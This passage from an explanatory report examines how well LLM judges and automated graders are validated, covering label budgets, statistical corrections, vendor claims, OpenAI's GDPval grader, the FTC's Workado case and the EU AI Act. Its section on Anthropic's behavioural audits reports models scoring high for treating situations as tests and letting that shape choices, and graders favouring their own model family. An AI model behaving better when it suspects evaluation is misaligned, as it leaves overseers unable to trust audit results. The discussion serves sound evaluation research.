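The contrast that the paper emphasises, 34% against 9%, compares two different methods. With temperature scaling in both cases, 16 local labels reduced the rate of harm only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Local labels helped more with Platt scaling. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Platt scaling transferred from another task made the probabilities worse on average, while 16 local labels improved them and never did harm.

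Sixteen labels can be enough to fit one or two numbers, but they can't measure an error rate precisely. If a judge accepted 14 of 16 correct answers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 64% to 97%.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to predict harmful transfers from the gap in accuracy between two tasks, but the gap was unreliable. A formal test based on it detected only 13% of the harmful transfers, even with 1,024 labels from each task. A team with a few hundred labels should use them to recalibrate the judge instead of testing whether the old calibration still holds.

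### Checking the comparison itself

To compare two versions or conditions fairly, the judge needs to have the same average error in both. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the average error in a condition as

$$b = (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta) - (1 - q_1)\,\theta$$

which is the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two values of $b$. In the two-language example, $b$ is −1 point in English and +20 points in the second language, which turns a true gap of −15 into a measured gap of +6.

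Crayton tested this on six models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up messages neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it to give an answer. An automated grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 was 0.916, which most researchers would call good. But the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of message. Each type had only 48 answers, so part of that range could be due to chance.

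Crayton then had a separate rater label 300 matched cases under four types of message. In the automated grader's labels, one pressure message raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral message, but in the rater's labels the increase was 2.3 points, which could be chance. Two other comparisons had the same direction in both sets of labels. The rater was a language model, so the study shows how two automated methods differ but can't establish which was right.

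The Rogan–Gladen correction helped little here. In one comparison, the difference was 11.3 points by the grader's scores and 7.0 by the rater's. The correction, based on 48 labelled answers for each message, gave an estimate of 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton recommends first labelling matched cases to see whether the direction of the difference holds, and collecting more labels for a correction only if the study needs one. Even the matched check took 2,400 ratings, because two raters each labelled four answers per case for 300 cases.

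### What local labels cost

To estimate a rate $q$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1 - q)}{d^2}$$

labels. For a rate of 90% and a margin of five points, that is about 140. Sensitivity needs 140 correct answers and specificity needs 140 wrong ones, so one setting takes 280. Ten languages at three conversation lengths make 30 combinations, or 8,400 labelled items for one judge and one task. At three minutes each, that is 420 hours of work for a single rater, and long conversations take much more than three minutes.

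The raters' workload can be higher, because if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they have to read about 1,400 random answers to find 140 wrong ones. The team could write wrong answers itself, but planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. It could also have raters concentrate on answers that the judge rejected. The sample would then contain too many of the mistakes the judge catches, so the judge's specificity would look too high unless the team corrected for how it chose the answers.

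A method from Lee and colleagues can save some labels. After a pilot with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, it divides the remaining labels between the two kinds to narrow the final interval. For example, if the judge's two error rates are equal and it accepts 20% of the answers, the method uses about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones.

A team that has local labels should also ask whether it still needs the correction. Suppose it labels 280 randomly chosen answers in the second language from the example, and the judge scores a very large number of others. The team could use the labels in three ways.

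| Use of the 280 labels | Margin of error for the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average the human labels and ignore the judge | ±5.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction with local error rates | ±9.9 points |
| PPI++ with the local labels | ±5.0 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise because it divides by a J of only 0.5. Lee and colleagues compared it with human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, and none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both before the correction can be more precise than the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

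If the company only wants to know how accurate its chatbot is in Hindi today, a random sample of human labels, perhaps combined with the judge's labels through PPI++, is the better choice. Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity makes more sense if the judge will block individual replies or if the company expects the judge's error rates to hold for later versions of the chatbot.

### Pooling and prioritising

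Pooling can reduce the 8,400 labels if the combinations resemble one another. A common method estimates each combination's error rate as a weighted average of its own result and the average over all combinations. The overall average then counts for about as much as

$$\frac{q(1 - q)}{s^2}$$

local labels, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across combinations. If the rates are around 90% and vary by five points, pooling is worth about 36 labels in each combination. If they vary by 15 points, it is worth only four.

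Pooling can hide the exceptions the company most needs to find. Suppose specificity is typically 90% and the company assumes it varies by five points, but in one language it is 60%. With 40 local labels for that language, the pooled estimate would be about 74%. The company should therefore estimate the variation from its own data and also look at each combination's unpooled result.

The company could also check every combination briefly before measuring any thoroughly. Labeling 50 random answers in each of the 30 combinations would take 1,500 labels. With 50 answers, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point inflation in the two-language example, but it would usually miss a 5-point inflation. If six combinations failed and the company added about 230 labels to each, the total would be around 2,900, a third of the original figure.

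Published advice supports some human checking in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* asks researchers whether they had people evaluate at least a subset of the data for each language, and asks them to document the raters' language skills and subject knowledge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) calls for validating both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before deployment, particularly when the results affect content moderation or the choice of a model. It adds that its results do not justify excluding low-resource languages.

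Within those limits, the company should mostly label chats where an error would do the most harm and where earlier studies give reason to expect one. For example, it should label more Bengali chats about medical emergencies than English chats about opening hours, even if the Bengali chats are much rarer.

The labels also keep some of their value when the company changes its judge. Fiedler notes that a team can run the new judge on the same labelled answers and calculate new error rates without paying the raters again.

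## What do vendors and laboratories say about their graders' limits?

A company that buys a ready-made grader may need fewer labels of its own if the seller has already tested it on similar material. To find out, the company has to read the seller's documentation closely, because sellers often list much more as supported than anyone has tested.

### Eight languages or more than 100

Microsoft sells safety classifiers that detect violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in text and images. On the catalogue page *Azure AI Content Safety*, last updated in September 2024, it lists "Support more than 100 languages" as a benefit. On the newer product page, where the service is part of Foundry Safety, Microsoft names eight languages in which it has "specifically trained and tested" the models: English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It adds that the service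 can work in other languages, but that the quality might vary and customers should always do their own testing.

In a blog post about the text classifier, Microsoft gives a third version, saying that the model "has been trained on more than 100 languages" but is designed to support the same eight. The figure of 100 refers to training data here but to supported languages elsewhere.

The terms "supported", "trained on" and "tested on" mean different things. A language may be called "supported" merely because the software accepts text in it and returns a score. "Trained on" means that the training data included some text in the language, perhaps very little and perhaps without safety labels. "Tested on" means that someone compared the classifier's output with correct labels, but a buyer still needs to know the result. The product page gives no accuracy figure for any of the eight languages.

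Microsoft may have started with a language model trained on text in over 100 languages, then trained it to recognise harm in eight, which would explain the two numbers. The catalogue page also promises that user data "is not stored after the translation process", although the service doesn't translate anything, so some of the text may come from a page about another product.

The classifier may still work well in many of the other languages, since models' skills often transfer between languages, though unevenly. Jev, the cheap judge that Liu and colleagues tested, gave the same verdicts in Albanian as in English nearly every time, but far less often in Yoruba. A phone company with Hindi customers can't tell from Microsoft's pages whether the classifier's results in Hindi would be more like Jev's in Albanian or in Yoruba.

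The limits also depend on the feature. In its language-support documentation, Microsoft restricts three features to English: custom categories, the detection of copyrighted material and groundedness detection, which checks whether an answer follows from its source documents. On the product page, only custom categories carry a warning about English. Customers don't have to specify a text's language, so a product can start sending Hindi messages to the classifier without anyone deciding to do so.

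### A match within two levels

Microsoft's Foundry platform also includes evaluators that developers run on an AI application before release. A language model rates the severity of each output from 0 to 7 for the same four kinds of harm. Microsoft lists multi-turn chat as a supported use in a transparency note about these evaluators, and offers them for agents as well as models in its reference documentation.

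The test behind them was narrower. For each kind of harm, people and the automated evaluator both labelled 500 single-turn English texts, 250 generated images and 250 items that combined text and images. The note is more frank than most product documents about the gap between supported and tested uses. In it, Microsoft acknowledges that the findings might not generalise to other languages and that multi-turn conversations need more experiments. Microsoft also tells customers to have people review the results.

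Microsoft gives no figures for its results, reporting only a high rate of approximate matches for self-harm and sexual content and a lower rate for violence and hate. The guidelines for the human raters and the automated evaluator had also diverged, most of all for hate.

An approximate match could be a weak standard. Microsoft counted matches at three tolerances: the same level, within one level and within two. Two raters picking at random from the eight levels would be within two levels of each other 53% of the time (34 of 64 combinations). By default, an evaluator passes any output it rates 3 or lower. If the evaluator rates a text 3 and a person rates it 5, they match within two levels, even though the text would fail at the person's rating.

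Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about what the hate evaluator covers. The reference documentation describes hate based on religion, sexual orientation and ability, among other factors. According to the transparency note, the evaluator does not yet cover religion, sexuality or disability. A developer who reads only the reference documentation could take a low score as evidence that an application doesn't insult religious minorities.

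In its full list of evaluators, which includes translation applications, Microsoft advises developers to add the risk and safety evaluators to "all applications". But in its transparency note, Microsoft says these evaluators are best used with English text. Both statements are easy to find, but someone setting up an evaluation is more likely to read the list.

The list also contains evaluators for agents, which check such things as whether an agent chose the right tool or finished its task. It gives no figures for how often they agree with people. Microsoft labels several of them as previews and doesn't recommend previews for production, but this label is a poor guide to the evidence. Tool Call Accuracy isn't a preview, and the list has no validation figure for it either. (The accuracy in its name is the agent's.)

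### Agreement figures in sellers' guides

Companies that sell evaluation tools often publish guides to LLM judges, and these rely on a few general agreement figures. Weights & Biases' *Exploring LLM-as-a-Judge* says that judges can reach high agreement with people "across diverse tasks", citing the 80% agreement figure from MT-Bench. It then claims that if the developer adjusts the prompt, one judge can assess medical answers, legal analysis, code and customer support without expert human evaluators for each field.

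The evidence from specialist fields contradicts the last part of that claim. On Buckley and colleagues' medical tasks, the best judge varied by task and could be identified only from the physicians' scores. The guide does say later that judges are sensitive to small changes in the prompt and shouldn't make final decisions in medicine or law. That advice is sound, but it doesn't fit well with the earlier claim.

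Splunk is more careful. It contrasts the 80% agreement on general tasks with only 64–68% agreement between "off-the-shelf" judges and experts, and says that a generic judge isn't reliable enough for production on its own. The lower figures match those from Szymanski and colleagues' study of diet and mental health advice, but the researchers got those results after telling GPT-4 to act as an expert.

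Splunk calls 64–68% agreement with experts a ceiling and uses it to argue that legal review, customer support and coding assistants all need their own judges. The figures come from 50 questions in two fields and one 2024 judge, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Splunk also omits that the experts agreed with one another only 72–75% of the time, which makes the judge look worse than it was. The guide mentions human disagreement when it presents the 80% figure but not the lower ones.

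Splunk sells tools for building custom judges, so it benefits from both figures. The first gives customers a reason to use LLM judges, and the second a reason to pay for better ones. Its advice to check a judge against human labels is still correct. Splunk also claims that the same model's accuracy can range from 60% to 95% depending on the prompt, but this is harder to assess because the guide cites no study for it.

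### OpenAI's grader for professional work

Laboratories describe some of their research graders in more detail than vendors describe their products. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) presents OpenAI's test of how well AI models do tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison took 109 minutes on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 for the 220 public tasks.

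To measure agreement, they gave each comparison a score of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is an expert's score and $A$ the grader's, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The paper describes the grader's agreement rate as "only 5% below" the experts' rate. Choosing between the two pieces of work by coin toss would give 50% agreement, so the grader's rate is about three quarters of the way from chance to the experts' rate.

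Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell apart from a professional's. Ignoring ties, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with experts about 87% of the time on GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, but only about 61% of the time on GPT-5, which won 39%. As models get closer to professionals, a grader has to judge the work itself to reach high agreement.

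The grader was also less reliable on OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. This lower reliability matters a good deal for a benchmark that compares models from different companies.

The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code and has trouble with sounds other than speech. The 65.7% therefore covers only the remaining tasks, and only the attempts for which the grader returned a valid score. This is a good example of stating the limits of a validation, since users can see which tasks fall outside it and why.

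OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls its grader experimental and "not yet as reliable as expert graders", and says that OpenAI doesn't use it to replace them. OpenAI offers the grader as a public service, so other people can still use it that way. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, documents a run in which an automated grader based on GPT-5 gave a higher score than the 34.6% for wins and ties on OpenAI's official leaderboard. The run's confidence interval came from grading each piece of work three times, which wouldn't reveal a grader that is consistently too generous.

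### Anthropic's automated audits

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when a laboratory calls a new model safer than the last one, it means that the new model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The paper describes that claim as "only as sound as the eval behind it".

One of Anthropic's main tests is its automated behavioural audit. An AI investigator puts the model under test into invented situations, playing the user and making up the results of tool calls, and a separate judge model scores what the model does. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Anthropic has based prominent claims on the results, calling Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" and reporting in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1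 was a slight regression.

To interpret such a ranking, a reader needs to know how often people who read the same transcripts agree with the judge, and whether they agree equally often for both models. False alarms are much easier for people to check for than missed cases. Suppose a bad behaviour occurs in 23 of the 2,300 sessions, and the judge catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It will flag about 41 sessions, 18 of them correctly. A researcher can read all 41 in a day or two and remove the false alarms. Finding the five missed cases would mean reading up to 2,259 unflagged sessions, which would take about 375 hours at ten minutes each.

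*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by researchers who automated parts of alignment auditing at Anthropic, names validation and the amount of researchers' time required as the two major challenges for these audits. One way to estimate what audits miss is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the audit finds it, though real faults may be better hidden.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, praises Anthropic's report on that model as thorough and honest about its limits, but points out that the evaluators come mostly from the same family of models as the model under test. Agreement among evaluators that share assumptions is weak evidence, as with the panels of judges in Indian languages.

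Even if the judge grades every transcript correctly, an audit will also make a model look safer than it is with real users if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

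Anthropic sometimes declines to draw a conclusion from a test because of the test's limits. In its report on Mythos 5.1, it classified a test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the model was trying to persuade simulated people.

For another grader, Anthropic reports agreement with a different AI system instead of with people. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

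These figures can't show how much harm both systems miss. They may also understate Claude's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that its assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier is the standard, any such misuse it misses counts as a false positive for Claude.

If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful by the classifier's standard, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce almost 10,000 false flags per million conversations, alongside 780 correct ones. Claude therefore gives each flagged conversation a priority score for human review, and Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several. These figures apply only to Fable 5, because the grader changes with each new Claude model.

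### Workado's 98.3%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has brought one case against a seller that advertised a tool's accuracy on one kind of text to people who would use it on another. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, concerns a program that labels text as AI-generated or human. Workado sold the program mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised an accuracy of 98.3%. It said that the program had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

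According to the complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, made the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it for free with their test results. The 98.3% figure was for academic text. On other text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC alleges that Workado never tested the program on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

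The FTC's documents describe the 53% in different ways. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC called it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and the complaint says that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the sensitivity, which covers AI-written text only. If it comes from the same test as the 74.5%, and half the texts in that test were AI-written, the model's specificity was

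$$2 \times 74.5\% - 53.2\% = 95.8\%$$

The detector would then have missed almost half of the AI-written texts but seldom accused a human writer, which is much better than chance. The advertisement would still be wrong, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. But the main victims would then be customers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human and were often wrongly reassured that it would.

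Workado settled with the FTC, and the final order bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must describe it on its web pages within a day of making a claim.

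The order binds only Workado, and no court ruled on the allegations. But the law behind it covers deceptive claims in general, so a US seller that advertised an LLM judge's English accuracy to customers who grade Hindi could face a similar complaint. A vaguer claim, such as Microsoft's statement that quality might vary, would be much harder to call deceptive.

The students published the weaker results alongside the strong one. Someone else then turned the model into a product and left out the limits, much as later guides left out the conditions on MT-Bench's 80% figure.

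### Seven graders compared

The table sets out what the makers' documents, or the FTC's in Workado's case, contain about each grader.

| Grader | Described use | Tested on | Result given | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure text classifier | Over 100 languages on the catalogue page | Eight languages | No figures on the product page | Do your own testing |
| Azure custom categories | Harms that the customer defines | Not stated on the product page | "Work well in English only" | Expect quality to vary in other languages |
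| Foundry risk and safety evaluators | Text and images, multi-turn chat, agents | English single turns, and images | High or lower match rates, without numbers | Have people review the results |
| Foundry agent evaluators | Tool calls and completed tasks | Not stated in the list | None in the list | Keep previews out of production |
| OpenAI's GDPval grader | Work files from 44 occupations | 208 public tasks | 65.7%, against 70.8% between experts | Prefer expert graders |
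| Claude's self-assessment | Misuse in whole conversations | Another classifier's flags | 78% of flags, 94% of high-priority ones | Use with other safeguards |
| Workado's detector | Any text from several AI systems | Academic and other text, by its original developers | 98.3% on academic text, at most 74.5% on other text | None in the complaint |

Of the seven graders, only GDPval's has a figure for how well people agree. The most specific numbers come from a research paper, a laboratory's blog and a law enforcement agency. The four product entries, all from Microsoft, give useful warnings but no accuracy figure that a customer could compare with a rival product's. Comparing the two groups is somewhat unfair, because a research grader does one job for one team while a product has to serve thousands of customers with different needs.

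### What Article 13 will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, with the metrics, for which they tested it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the test data and the system's performance for particular groups of people.

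Most graders of chatbots fall outside this rule. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or education. A program that marks students' exams would normally be high-risk, but the phone company's judge of support chats would not. If a hiring system contains a safety classifier, the provider has to state the accuracy of the whole system, so the provider has a reason to ask the classifier's maker for figures.

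These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed purposes. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Article 13 doesn't oblige a provider to test every language, because the provider can narrow the intended purpose, for example by offering an exam marker only for German and French. But the Act defines that purpose by the provider's sales material as well as its instructions, so a provider that advertised an exam marker for more than 100 languages would have trouble arguing later that it meant only eight. A warning that "the quality might vary" would probably not satisfy Article 13 either, because it gives no level of accuracy. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but providers can be fined for breaching these duties.

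### Who should do the testing?

Vendors have good reasons to leave tests to customers. Microsoft says that some fields treat certain content as more sensitive than others do, and that its evaluations can't replace testing designed for a particular application and its users. Splunk makes a similar point about company policies, which a general judge hasn't been given. Vendors usually can't read their customers' chats, and they can't test every combination of language, task and length.

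There is also a case for broad claims. If Microsoft blocked every language it hadn't tested, a small company in Nairobi would have no classifier for Swahili, and an untested one may well be better than none. The professional standards for testing partly accept leaving this decision to users, since they require a user who goes beyond the recommended uses to justify doing so.

These arguments are weaker for conditions that many customers share, such as a language, than for conditions peculiar to one customer, such as a bank's escalation policy. The 280 labels needed to measure a judge's two error rates in one language take about 14 hours at three minutes each. If 1,000 customers each did this for Hindi, they would spend 14,000 hours on work that the vendor could do once. Many wouldn't do it, and those that did would rarely publish the results, so the next customer would have to repeat the work.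 A test by the vendor would show whether Hindi was a problem at all, though it wouldn't cover everything about a customer's chats.

Vendors also control updates, which can make the results of a customer's own test out of date. If vendors want customers to do the testing, they should at least announce changes and keep the old version available long enough for customers to compare the two.

Competition discourages vendors from publishing more about their graders' limits. If one vendor reports 70% agreement in Hindi and another just lists Hindi as supported, many buyers will prefer the second, even though they know less about its product. Large customers can reduce this problem by asking every bidder for results on the same kind of material, along with the number of items and the agreement between human raters. Vendors that haven't tested Hindi will then have to say so.
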